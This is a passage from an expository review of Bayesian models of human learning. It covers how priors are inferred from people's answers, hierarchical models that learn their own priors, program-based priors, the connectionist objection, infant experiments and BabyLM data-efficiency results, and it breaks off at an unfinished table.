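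This distribution gives the probability of various shapes if the animal is a giraffe. It is therefore a likelihood, rather than a prior, for someone trying to tell giraffes from horses. It would be a prior for someone who hears that a giraffe is behind a fence and has to guess its shape. The method also depends on how people turn probabilities into choices. Someone with the same belief who picked A nine times out of ten would appear to think A nine times as probable as B. Someone who always picked the better figure would soon settle on a single ideal giraffe.

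### Working backward from answers

In 2017 Sean Tauber, Danielle Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers argued that researchers often mix up two uses of Bayesian models. One use is to compute the optimal answer and check whether people give it. The other is to describe how people reason, without claiming that they reason well. In a descriptive model, the prior is whatever people actually believe, and researchers can estimate it from people's answers. In their three case studies, the two uses led to different models and different conclusions about the mind.

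For example, a student might hear that a pharaoh has ruled for 11 years and predict a total reign of 23 years. With an Erlang prior, the best prediction after t years is t + 0.69β, so her β must be about 17. The median reign under that prior is 29 years, which is the estimate of what she considers typical.

The calculation assumes she treats the 11-year mark as a random moment in the reign. If she treats it only as a lower limit, the same answer of 23 implies a β of about 10.6 and a typical reign of 18 years. Her beliefs would then be fairly close to the records, which give about 16 years. As with films, the answer alone is not enough to separate the prior from the likelihood.

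Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked other students directly, and the median answer was 30 years, which is close to the estimate of 29 and far from 18. Few priors are this easy to ask about, though. Nobody can report the prior probability that "fep" means "dog" compared with "whitish dog".

If researchers stop claiming that people are optimal, one of Bowers and Davis's complaints about adjustable priors no longer applies, because the adjusted prior is now the result and not an excuse for a poor fit. But the match between the model and people's answers is no longer evidence of Bayesian inference, as with the predictions about time spent on hold. To get that evidence, researchers have to use the estimated prior to predict something else, such as the same people's answers about a pharaoh who has ruled for 30 years.

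### Which logical rules people find simple

Researchers can also write several priors by hand and use people's answers to choose among them. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, did this on a large scale for concepts that people define by rules. They assumed that people build such rules in a "language of thought", a mental language with a few basic operations such as "and" and "not". They wanted to find out which operations are basic.

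Any such language has a bias, because it makes some rules short and others long. For example, with only "and", "or" and "not", the rule "red or square, but not both" can be written as "red and not square, or square and not red", which uses five operations. It takes only one if the language has a basic operation for "one but not both". "Red or square" takes one operation in either language. If people find "red or square, but not both" much harder to learn than "red or square", that suggests they lack the "one but not both" operation. Goodman's argument about "grue" implies that no rule is simple in itself, and Piantadosi and colleagues use this dependence on language to discover which rules are simple for people.

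Researchers taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people online. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language that applied to some of the objects in a set. Each set contained one to five objects that varied in shape, color and size. For each of 25 sets, participants marked the objects they thought were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen during later sets. Some concepts were simple, such as "circle". Others, such as "the same shape as one of the largest", depended on the other objects in the set.

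People were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for someone who guesses but says "wudsy" exactly as often as it is true. For example, if a concept applies to 30% of objects, such a person would be right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Many people seemed to grasp a concept suddenly, making errors up to some point and hardly any afterwards.

The prior for each candidate language assigns a probability to every step in building a rule and multiplies these probabilities, so longer rules are generally less probable. The researchers estimated the step probabilities from people's answers to one sequence of examples for each concept, then tested the model on a second sequence. They compared 13 models on the concepts that need only logical connectives, and the table shows six of the models. The last column gives the difference in log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model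 made people's answers to the second sequence. A larger difference means worse predictions.

| Model | Variation in answers explained | Variation in average difficulty explained | Gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% | 60% | 0 |
| The same without "implies" | 88% | 64% | 8 |
| "And", "or", "not" | 87% | 70% | 130 |
| Only "not both" | 84% | 61% | 519 |
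| All five connectives, but a flat prior over rules | 77% | 6% | 2,825 |
| Similarity to earlier examples, no rules | 55% | 15% | 7,338 |

The clearest result is in the fifth row, where the model has the same connectives as the best one but no preference for short rules. It explains almost none of the differences in difficulty between concepts, so people evidently favor rules that are short in some logical language.

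The evidence about which logical language people use is weaker. People's answers count against a language built only from "not both", which can express everything the other connectives can, but only clumsily. The best four languages were too close to separate, and their order changed when the researchers repeated the computation. In one statistical test, there was no reliable difference between the best language and one with just "and", "or" and "not". The simpler language was better at predicting how hard each concept was on average. For concepts that involve whole sets, the answers favored a language that can express that some or all objects have a property, but not one that can also express such statements about properties themselves.

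### Labels treated as noise

The models' fit also depended on the likelihood. When the researchers fitted the amount of noise, most models treated a little under half of the labels as random, although every label in the experiment was correct. If exactly half are random, and a random label is equally likely to be "wudsy" or "not wudsy", a label agrees with the true rule 75% of the time. An object that contradicts a rule then only cuts the odds of that rule to a third of what they were, whereas a learner who assumed that every label was correct would reject the rule immediately.

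Participants may really have doubted what they saw, but it seems more likely that they forgot examples, lost concentration or didn't think of the right rule until late. The model has a separate setting for memory, which makes an example ten steps back count about a tenth as much as a recent one. It has no setting for failing to think of a rule, because it assumes the learner has every rule available from the start. Slowness in finding the right rule would therefore show up as noise, a stronger preference for short rules, or both.

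An estimate of a learner's prior depends on how much each observation is assumed to shift the learner's beliefs. Suppose a learner gives a short rule odds of 27 to 1 over a longer one, then sees three objects that fit only the longer rule. If each object shifts the odds by a factor of three, the two rules are now equally probable. They would also be equally probable if the learner had started at 1,000 to 1 and each object shifted the odds by a factor of ten. Data from many concepts and long sequences help to separate the two explanations, but only if the model assumes the right form for the likelihood.

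The results also depend on which candidate languages the experimenters compared. All of the languages began with the shapes, colors and sizes that the experimenters had chosen, and the comparison could not select a basic operation that nobody had proposed. Piantadosi and colleagues picked the 108 concepts by hand and acknowledge that these may not be typical of human concepts. They also note that people can understand "not both" and might rely on it in other tasks. Other researchers have since fitted the answers with a neural network, which does not require anyone to choose the basic operations.

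### Where a measured prior comes from

All of these experiments tested adults. An undergraduate who expects longer bars to be taller may have learned this from graphs and from everyday objects, whose length and height tend to increase together. The expectation may also come from how the brain represents size. The chains would be the same in either case. Griffiths and Kalish say that a prior in their sense need not be innate or specific to language. Piantadosi and colleagues similarly allow that some of the basic operations they found may have been learned in childhood.

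A measured prior gives theories of learning a specific result to explain. If experience produces the preference for rising lines, a model that starts without this preference should learn it from the pairs of quantities that people encounter. The model should also learn to give falling lines a lower but non-negligible probability.

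## Simulations in which a Bayesian model learns its own prior

Learners could acquire a prior from experience if they carried what they learned from one problem over to the next. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by placing a prior on its prior and applying Bayes' rule both to the current problem and to the whole family of similar problems.

Kemp (2008), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, lists proposed constraints on learning, or biases, in 12 areas, including word meanings, number, kinship, physics and music, and expects some to be innate and others learned. Researchers have tested hierarchical models mostly in simulations, in which they give the model data and check which bias it acquires. A successful simulation shows that such data are enough to produce the bias, given everything the researchers built in, but not that people acquired it in the same way.

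### Bags of marbles

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example of Nelson Goodman's. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. A single marble is weak evidence about a bag, but she will expect the rest to be black because every earlier bag had only one color. Goodman called "each bag in this stack has marbles of one color" an overhypothesis, a general belief about what kinds of hypotheses tend to be true.

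To put this into numbers, let p be the share of black marbles in a bag. A simple prior for p is a Beta distribution with two equal parameters:

P(p) ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(a−1)

The number a controls how mixed the bags tend to be. If a is 0.1, most of the probability lies near p = 0 and p = 1, so nearly every bag has almost only one color. If a is 10, most bags are close to half black and half white. If a is 1, every share is equally probable. The learner behaves as if she had already seen a black marbles and a white ones, so after she draws one black marble, the probability that the next one from the same bag is black is

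P(next is black | one black) = (a + 1) / (2a + 1)

This is 0.92 if a is 0.1, 0.67 if a is 1, and 0.52 if a is 10.

An ordinary Bayesian model has a fixed value of a. A hierarchical model infers a from earlier bags. Suppose the learner has drawn two marbles from each. By the same formula, the two match with probability (a + 1)/(2a + 1) and differ with probability a/(2a + 1). If m bags gave matching pairs and x bags gave mixed pairs, then

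P(pairs | a) ∝ [(a + 1)/(2a + 1)]^m × [a/(2a + 1)]^x

The table shows the result for a learner who considers only three values of a and initially gives each a probability of one third. The last column is her prediction for a new bag after one black marble, averaged over the three values.

| Earlier bags, two marbles from each | a = 0.1 | a = 1 | a = 10 | Next marble is black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
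| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 70% |
| 5 matching pairs | 79% | 16% | 5% | 86% |
| 20 matching pairs | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 92% |
| 2 matching pairs, 3 mixed pairs | 1% | 35% | 64% | 58% |

In every row, she has drawn the same single marble from the same new bag. Only her experience with other bags differs.

A learner with limited time does better to sample many bags than to study a few closely. Kemp and colleagues simulated 64 marbles drawn from single-color bags, and their model was most confident that bags in general have one color when given two marbles from each of 32 bags. By the formula, 32 matching pairs are about 27,000 times as likely if a is 0.1 as if a is 1. For two bags with 32 matching marbles each, the ratio is only about 127, because after the first few marbles from a bag, the rest are mostly evidence about that bag alone. One marble from each of 64 bags gives no information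 about a, since the first marble from a bag is equally likely to be black or white whatever a is.

The full model of Kemp and colleagues also learns the average color mix across bags and can handle more than two colors. They applied it to a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, in which people imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese man from an unfamiliar island tribe. People concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but estimated a much lower rate of obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin color, while obesity rates varied from 10% to 40%. Given one member of a new tribe, the model predicted that about 99% of the tribe would share his skin color, but it predicted that most of the tribe was obese only after data on many more obese members. A version with a fixed prior predicted 75% for both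 features, as the formula does when a is 0.5.

Kemp and colleagues invented the data on those 20 tribes to stand in for a lifetime of experience with human groups, and Nisbett's participants never saw them. The simulation therefore shows how people could have learned to treat the two features differently, if their experience was roughly like the invented data.

### What stays hand-coded in the marble model

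The learner no longer needs a researcher to tell her how mixed the bags are, but the researcher still supplies four other things:

- The Beta family. With equal parameters, a Beta distribution has one peak in the middle, two at the extremes, or none. No value of a describes a stack in which every bag has three quarters of one color and one quarter of the other, so the model could not learn that pattern from any number of bags.
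- Color as a feature. A learner who sorted emeralds into grue and not grue could learn just as easily that every box of emeralds is uniformly grue.
- The grouping into bags. The model knows which marbles came from the same bag. If someone tipped them all onto a table, it could not learn how mixed the bags had been.
- The prior on a. This matters least, because every bag provides evidence about a. A learner who started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a = 1 over a = 0.1 would favor a = 0.1 by about 27 to 1 after 32 matching pairs.

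A richer model can learn some of the grouping. Kemp and colleagues gave one version two categories of solid objects, each with a typical shape, and two categories of non-solid substances, each with a typical material. They did not specify how many kinds of category there were. Under the model's prior, a new category joins an existing kind with a probability proportional to the number of categories already in that kind, or starts a new kind with a probability proportional to 0.5. The second category has a two-thirds chance of joining the first and a one-third chance of starting a new kind. From eight examples, the model inferred that there were two kinds. It then extended names for new solid objects by shape and names for new substances by material, much as young children do.

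An ordinary Bayesian model could make the same predictions if it had a sufficiently complicated prior over all the bags at once, and averaging over *a* produces such a prior. The hierarchical model therefore stays within its original hypothesis space, as the regress argument implies. But it lets a researcher write down a few simple assumptions at the top level that generate a complicated prior nobody would have thought to write directly. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the assumptions at the top are simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

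### Trees, rings and lines

Kemp and Tenenbaum themselves chose a tree for their model of animal anatomy and a map for their model of cities. In a 2008 article, they had a model choose the form from eight options: separate clusters, a line, a ranked order, a ring, a hierarchy, a tree, a grid and a cylinder. A structure in this model is a set of points connected by links. It starts as a single point, and each form has a rule for splitting a point in two and linking the new points to their neighbors. In a line, for example, one new point takes the left link, the other takes the right, and a new link connects them.

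The model looks for the form F and the structure S that best explain the data D:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first factor is high if neighbors in the structure have similar features. The second is higher for structures with few points and lower for flexible forms. A line is a special case of a grid, so a grid can fit anything that a line can. But the grid form divides its probability among many more structures, so the line is more probable unless fitting the data requires a second dimension.

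Tenenbaum and colleagues report that the model arranged animals in a tree based on their features, Supreme Court justices on a line from liberal to conservative based on their votes, colors in a ring based on how similar people judged them, and the world's cities on a cylinder that resembled latitude and longitude. The form also depended on the amount of data. The model produced separate clusters when it had five features of each animal and a tree when it had 20. Children also sort things into separate groups before they learn that categories contain other categories, but the resemblance is loose because adults compiled the model's list of features.

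Choosing one of eight equally probable forms takes only 3 bits of information. The researchers had already defined the forms, including trees and rings. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* applies the same approach to how people transfer knowledge between tasks, with only two forms to choose from.

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, do without the menu. Their model can connect groups of objects in any pattern, and its prior only favors having few links:

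P(S) ∝ e^(−β × number of links)

With β set to 6, as in most of the simulations, an extra link is worth adding only if it makes the data about 400 times more likely. This prior contains no description of a ring, but the model still arranged the colors in one. For the justices, it found a line with a few extra links among the conservatives. For the animals, it found a largely tree-like structure, but also linked whales, dolphins and seals to fish and penguins. It could also handle data that fit no simple form, such as the votes of 98 US senators, where it connected the parties through one moderate Democrat and two moderate Republicans.

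This does reduce hand-coding, but it has drawbacks. The model can find a ring but cannot identify it as a ring, so it could not look for another one in a new domain. Lake and colleagues also raised β to 18 for the two largest datasets to make the results easier to interpret, and they know of no general method for choosing β.

### Learning the pattern before the details

Hierarchical models can learn general principles before they master many of the details. In an example that Tenenbaum and colleagues describe, based on 2006 work by Vikash Mansinghka and colleagues, a learner is given 16 yes-or-no facts about each patient and has to find out what causes what. Six are diseases and ten are symptoms, but the learner doesn't know which are which.

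There are about 10^46 possible causal networks. If the learner knew which facts were diseases, and that causal links run only from diseases to symptoms, only 60 links would be possible. Each could be present or absent, leaving 2^60 (about 10^18) networks.

A model without a higher level still inferred false links after 80 patients and recovered the network perfectly only after about 1,000. The hierarchical model had more to learn, because it also had to work out how to divide the facts into classes and which classes cause which. Yet it discovered after only 20 patients that one class causes the other, and after 80 it had nearly all the individual links right.

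The pattern is easier to learn than the links because the evidence for it accumulates across the network. A weak correlation between one disease and one symptom is poor evidence for that link. But dozens of weak correlations between the same two groups are strong evidence for the grouping, which then rules out most of the false links. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". The same effect appeared in a simulation in which Kemp and colleagues drew two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. The model became fairly certain about how mixed the bags were in general but remained unsure about any particular bag.

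Kemp and colleagues argue that infants may learn abstract expectations before they learn many details. This weakens a common argument for innateness, since psychologists often conclude that expectations must be inborn if infants have them before knowing many details. The simulations show that learning in this order is possible, but only where the higher level has few options and one of them is close to the truth. If the links between the 16 facts had no pattern, the extra level would not help.

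In 2011 Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum extended the approach to the concept of causation. Their learner observes events in several small causal systems. A candidate theory is a set of logical laws about how causes work in all of them. One such law is that an outside action on part of a system affects what that part causes but not what causes it. For example, moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The prior favors theories with short laws. The model settled on a correct theory after seeing a small sample of events from each system, and the theory then helped it learn the individual systems faster.

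Many developmental psychologists have treated "cause" as a concept that children must have from the start. The simulation shows that a learner could acquire it, provided the learner has a logical language for stating the laws and experience already divided into events, some with features that may mark them as outside actions. Tenenbaum and colleagues leave open whether children acquire the concept this way.

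### Grammar

Grammar is the best-known case for innate abstract knowledge. To turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Children rarely move the first, which would produce "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The correct rule depends on phrases rather than word order, because "the man who is hungry" is a single unit. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few such questions to learn the rule, so they must be born expecting sentences to have phrases inside phrases.

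Amy Perfors, Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested this argument in 2011 on adults' speech to one young child. They compared three descriptions of it: a list of the sentence types; a regular grammar, which builds sentences one word after another; and a context-free grammar, which can put phrases inside phrases. The prior favored grammars with few and short rules, and the likelihood favored those that made the observed sentences probable. A list fits the sentences perfectly but needs a new entry for each type, whereas a context-free grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it wherever one occurs.

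The list scored best on the few most frequent sentence types, but the context-free grammar scored best on the full set of more than 2,000. The context-free grammar could also analyze questions like the one about the hungry man, although the recordings contained none. A learner who can represent both kinds of grammar therefore doesn't have to be born with a preference for phrases. But the learner must already be able to represent both kinds. Perfors and colleagues also wrote the candidate grammars largely by hand and replaced every word with its part of speech, which a child has to work out too.

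*One model for the learning of language* removes the list of candidate grammars. Its learner is given strings of symbols and searches for a short program that could generate them. For the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, it found a program that writes an a at the start and a b at the end, then randomly chooses whether to do the same again in the middle. The program is equivalent to a context-free grammar, and the learner built it from simple operations such as joining strings and calling a function from within itself.

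### Priors made of programs

If the hypotheses are programs, a model can learn its prior from examples by estimating which instructions and combinations are common.

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a model that learned its own prior for handwritten characters. The model represents each character as a probabilistic program, which is computer code with random choices. The program chooses a number of strokes, builds each stroke from short pen movements, sets where the stroke starts relative to earlier ones, and adds some variation. From drawings of characters from 30 alphabets, the model learned which movements are common, how many strokes a character usually has, how strokes connect, and how much two drawings of the same character differ. These statistics formed its prior for characters in alphabets it had never seen.

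In the main test, people and models saw one new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the Bayesian model 3.3%. A neural network trained to judge whether two images showed the same character was wrong 8% of the time, and a more standard image-recognition network 13.5%. The Bayesian model could also draw new examples of a character it had seen once. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

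At the time, many researchers took these results as evidence that learning from one example requires structured programs. Networks have since caught up on recognition. A 2019 review by the model's creators included a network with an error rate of 1.5%, although it had trained on a larger set of characters. Networks trained only on the original alphabets still did worse than people. Recognizing a character from one example is therefore no longer good evidence for programs in particular. The program model also had some advantages in the comparison, because it learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, and the researchers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes.

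The character model learns how often to use each part of a program but not new kinds of instruction. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, also adds instructions. It starts with a small library of basic operations and a set of problems, then repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems, trying the more probable ones first.
2. It looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds them to the library as new routines.
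3. It trains a neural network, on past solutions and on problems it makes up from the library, to guess which routines a new problem will need.

The second step changes the prior. Suppose the library has ten operations, each equally probable at every step of a program. A particular 12-step program then has a prior probability of 1 in 10^12. Suppose also that ten of its steps consist of a five-step routine used twice. If DreamCoder adds this routine to the library as an eleventh operation, the program shrinks to four steps and its probability rises to 1 in 11^4, or about 1 in 15,000, which is 68 million times higher. A 12-step program that doesn't use the routine becomes about a third as probable as before, since each step now has 11 options.

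This speeds up the search enormously. For example, DreamCoder learned a routine for finding the largest number in a list, used it to build a routine for finding the nth largest, and used that to sort the whole list. Written in the original operations, the sorting program is so long that finding it by trying programs one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe. As with Perfors's typewriter, the set of programs DreamCoder can write stays the same, but it learns which ones to try first.

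A programmer still has to choose the first operations and the problems, which determine which routines are worth keeping. An explanation of how people think also needs evidence that people start with those operations. In *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought*, Romano, Salles and colleagues (2018) propose checking a researcher's choice of operations by adding a wide range of others, then using people's answers to find out which ones are needed.

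### The connectionist objection

In a 2010 exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, argued that learners do not select structures at all. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) objected that a model which infers the form of a domain has to pick from forms that somebody supplied, and that the real world fits none of them. A tree can group birds with birds and fish with fish, but predatory birds, fish and mammals also share properties with one another. They wrote that forcing all these relationships into one tree puts knowledge into "an ill-fitting procrustean bed".

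Their alternative is a network that receives an item and a context, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to produce "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". After each error, it slightly adjusts the strengths of its connections. Although the network isn't given a tree of categories, it first learns to tell plants from animals and later separates kinds of animal. If its training includes many dogs, it labels a goat a dog for a time, as a child might. It can also learn to rely on shape in one domain and color in another without a built-in rule about either.

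McClelland and colleagues also warn that a Bayesian analysis can go wrong from the start if the modeler misjudges what the learner is trying to do. Infants of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often reach there again after seeing someone hide it elsewhere. Many psychologists concluded that these infants lack the hypothesis that objects exist independently of what the infant does. But infants can make the same error when there is no hidden toy, and the error can disappear when someone changes the infant's posture between trials. McClelland and colleagues attribute the error to reaching habits, in which case a better prior about objects would do little to explain it.

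Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, reply that neural networks also have a hypothesis space, and Bayesian models just make theirs explicit. Training a network to reduce errors amounts to searching that space for a function with high posterior probability, under a prior that is either flat or favors small connection strengths. They also think that using a network is the stronger commitment, because it allows only one sort of representation, whereas Bayesian modelers can compare, for example, a tree with a map and keep whichever fits people's judgments better.

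They add that explicit structure helps with learning from language. A child who believes that dolphins are fish can hear that they are mammals and immediately draw new conclusions. A tree can represent this change by moving one branch, while a network usually has to adjust many connections over many examples. McClelland and colleagues doubt that people work this way. They think people can memorize the sentence about dolphins at once, but that deeper changes in their beliefs about animals take years.

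The reply is right that networks have biases too, but it doesn't answer the complaint that this particular menu was wrong. The sparse model from 2018 is a better answer because it kept explicit structures and Bayesian inference, dropped the menu, and allowed the links between whales and fish that a strict tree leaves out. Its general preference for few links is close to the domain-general bias that connectionists had recommended, so adopting it meant accepting a good part of their objection. The disagreement about dolphins is still useful because it suggests an experiment in which researchers tell people one such fact, then measure which of their other judgments change and how quickly.

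### How much hand-coding is left

The disease example gives a rough measure of how much a hierarchical model can learn that its designer would otherwise have to specify. Narrowing 10^46 networks to 10^18 takes about 93 bits of information. In an ordinary model, a researcher would supply those bits by declaring which facts are diseases and that only diseases cause symptoms. The hierarchical model learned them from a few dozen patients. The researcher still had to write a general method for sorting things into classes, but this required much less hand-coding, and the method would work as well for predators and prey or for teachers and pupils.

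In the model with eight forms, the built-in bias has mostly moved to a higher level. Researchers still had to define forms such as the tree and the ring, and the data only determined which one to use. The grammar study is similar, because the learner chose among kinds of grammar that linguists had already described. DreamCoder and the sparse model are in between, since they start from smaller, more general assumptions and build structures that nobody specified in advance.

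The priors at the top of the hierarchy also need an explanation. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Kemp (2006), in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive learning and reasoning*, suggest that priors on the most abstract principles could come from still more general knowledge or from conceptual resources that serve every domain. An assumption such as "prefer few links" is more plausibly innate than a finished tree of animals. But even a short assumption can be strong, as with the statement that all causes are diseases, which eliminates nearly every possible network.

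Some of the hand-coding is also in the data. The form-finding model received a table of 33 animals and 102 features, such as "has lungs" and "is warm-blooded". The medical model received complete records of 16 yes-or-no facts, and the grammar learner received words already sorted into nouns and verbs. Adults prepared these data before the simulations began, whereas a child who sees a seal on a rock has to discover for herself that it is one animal and that having lungs is worth noticing.

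## Evidence from children and from networks given a child's share of data

Children learn from messier data than the simulations of learned priors used, but they may also start with more built in. Infant experiments show which biases appear early. Neural networks trained on about as much language or video as a child gets show how much a fairly general learner can learn from that much data.

### What infants expect of objects

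Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. In a typical study, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until she loses interest, then sees two new ones. If she looks longer at the one that should be impossible, researchers often conclude that it surprised her.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back through a half circle. They then put a box in its path. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and in the other it swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with it before the box was added. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that infants also looked longer at the full swing when nothing was in the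 way. They offered a simpler explanation, that infants may just like to watch more movement.

Even when infants clearly have an expectation, its origin can be hard to determine. Philip Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. The infants later looked longer at two short rods than at one long rod, which suggests that they had assumed a single rod and found the two pieces new. When Alan Slater and colleagues tested newborns in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the long rod, as if they had originally seen two pieces. The expectation therefore seemed to develop in the first few months. But in 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns also treated the rod as one object when it moved in jumps, a kind of motion they can see better. The newborns in the earlier study may have had the expectation but been unable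 to see the motion well enough to apply it.

### Infants and random samples

The size principle assumes that examples are random draws, and infants seem to be sensitive to whether they are. In 2008 Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia had eight-month-olds watch an experimenter close her eyes and take five balls from a box. When she drew four red balls and one white one, infants looked longer if the box held mostly white balls than if it held mostly red ones. A random sample of five would have that mix about once in 2,200 tries if 90% of the balls were white, compared with about once in three if 90% were red. Infants' looking times did not show this difference when she took the balls from her pocket, which made the contents of the box irrelevant.

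Ernő Téglás, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) compared infants' looking times with probabilities from a Bayesian model. Twelve-month-olds watched three identical objects and one different object bounce around a container with an opening. A screen then hid the container, and one object came out. When the screen had been up only briefly, infants looked longer if the object that came out had last been seen far from the opening. After two seconds, when any object could have reached the opening, they looked longer if the different object came out. The model predicted this shift, and infants tended to look longer at outcomes to which it assigned lower probabilities. The researchers had written the model's rules of motion by hand, as in the model of falling towers.

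Hyowon Gweon, Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz (2010) measured what infants did instead of how long they looked. An experimenter took three blue balls from a box and squeezed each one to make it squeak, then gave a 15-month-old a yellow ball. Infants squeezed the yellow ball less often if the box held mostly yellow balls. If three quarters of the balls are yellow, the chance that three random draws are all blue is 1 in 64, so the experimenter had probably picked blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. When she took one blue ball from the mostly yellow box, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time, infants were more willing to squeeze the yellow one. They seem to distinguish random from selected examples, and the number game's likelihood depends on the same distinction.

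These results are good evidence that infants respond to probabilities before anyone teaches them about chance, but weaker evidence that infants compute posteriors. A long look can mean surprise, but infants also look longer at things they like, and sometimes prefer a familiar display to a new one. Each infant contributes only a few trials, so any match with a model is with group averages. Even the youngest infants in these three experiments were eight months old and had already seen many objects move and fall.

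### Learning which features matter

Dewar and Xu (2010) tested whether nine-month-olds can form an overhypothesis like the one about bags of marbles. An experimenter took objects from several boxes. Objects from the same box had the same shape but different colors. She then took two objects from a new box, the first of which had a new shape. Infants looked longer when the second object had a different shape from the first. They had seen only one object from the new box before the second appeared, so their expectation that the shapes would match must have come from the other boxes. The experiment shows that infants can form an overhypothesis within minutes, but not that they learned any particular bias this way at home.

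By the age of two or three, children who learn a name for a new solid object usually extend it to objects of the same shape, even if the color and material differ. In a training study that was closer to everyday learning, Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) tried to produce this shape bias early. Over nine weeks, 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects and heard their names. Each of the four names applied to two objects that matched in shape but little else. The researchers then named a new object and asked the children to find another with the same name among objects that matched it in shape, color or material. Trained children chose the one with the same shape, while untrained children of the same age showed no such preference.

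The trained children also learned new object names much faster outside the laboratory, according to vocabulary checklists their parents filled in. A second experiment repeated the result and showed that the gain depended on both the names and the consistent shapes. This makes extra attention or parents' enthusiasm a less likely explanation, although the groups were small.

The eight objects are like two marbles drawn from each of four bags. In the three-value marble example, four matching pairs raise the prediction of another match from 70% to 84%, so even this little training could plausibly have an effect. Smith's experiments show that experience with names can create a shape bias. It is less certain that ordinary experience creates the bias in most children, because the training was unusually orderly. The children could also already see shape as a feature separate from color, and the marble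 model needs that separation too.

### Millions of words against trillions

The best-known comparison between a child's data and a network's is in language. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite three estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. A child who has heard 30 million words by that age has heard about 16,000 a day, and at that rate would need almost 170,000 years to hear the trillion words that a large language model may train on.

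Griffiths and colleagues take this gap as evidence that language models lack humanlike inductive biases. But a word spoken to a child who is looking at a dog may be more informative than a word on a web page, which could also explain the gap. Training networks on smaller collections of text that are more like what children hear helps separate the two explanations.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is a large-scale test of networks given a child's share of data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words, and a new one for English, Dutch and Chinese. The main grammar test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A network passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability,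 so guessing scores 50%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best 2024 entry in the BabyLM Challenge scored 86% after training on 100 million words. Individual adults score close to 90%, and a group's majority answer is right 96% of the time. A 2023 entry scored 80% with 10 million words and only 85% with 100 million. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a collection of text and images added that year, but no entry trained on both beat the organizers' own models.

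The first two rounds let teams train their networks on the same text as many times as they liked. From 2025, the organizers capped the total training text, counting repeats, at ten times the word limit. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report that some networks matched a language model with 70 billion adjustable weights on the grammar test, but all fell short of people on broader tests of understanding. Changes to the architecture or the training task helped most. Many teams presented easier text first to imitate childhood, but this has brought no consistent benefit.

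The networks also failed to develop robust in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from a few examples without changing their weights. Large language models have this ability, and it is their closest equivalent to learning the word "fep" from three Dalmatians. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanisms for it appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion words or pieces of words.

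Results from the 2026 round are similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the public leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, below the 86% from 2024, perhaps partly because of the limit on rereading. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading models in the 10-million-word track as of September 8. They scored between 67% and 73% on grammar, but only between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%. Networks evidently learn much more about grammar than about how objects behave from ten million words of text.

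### Grammar that children rarely hear

General grammar tests mostly cover patterns that are common in any text, but arguments for innate grammar concern rules for which children hear little direct evidence, such as the rule for turning a sentence about the hungry man into a question. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tested networks on four such cases. They trained the networks on collections of 10 to 100 million words. In the collections of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. For three of the cases, the table compares their main type of network with children from earlier studies.

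| Rule | Younger children | Older children | Network, 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
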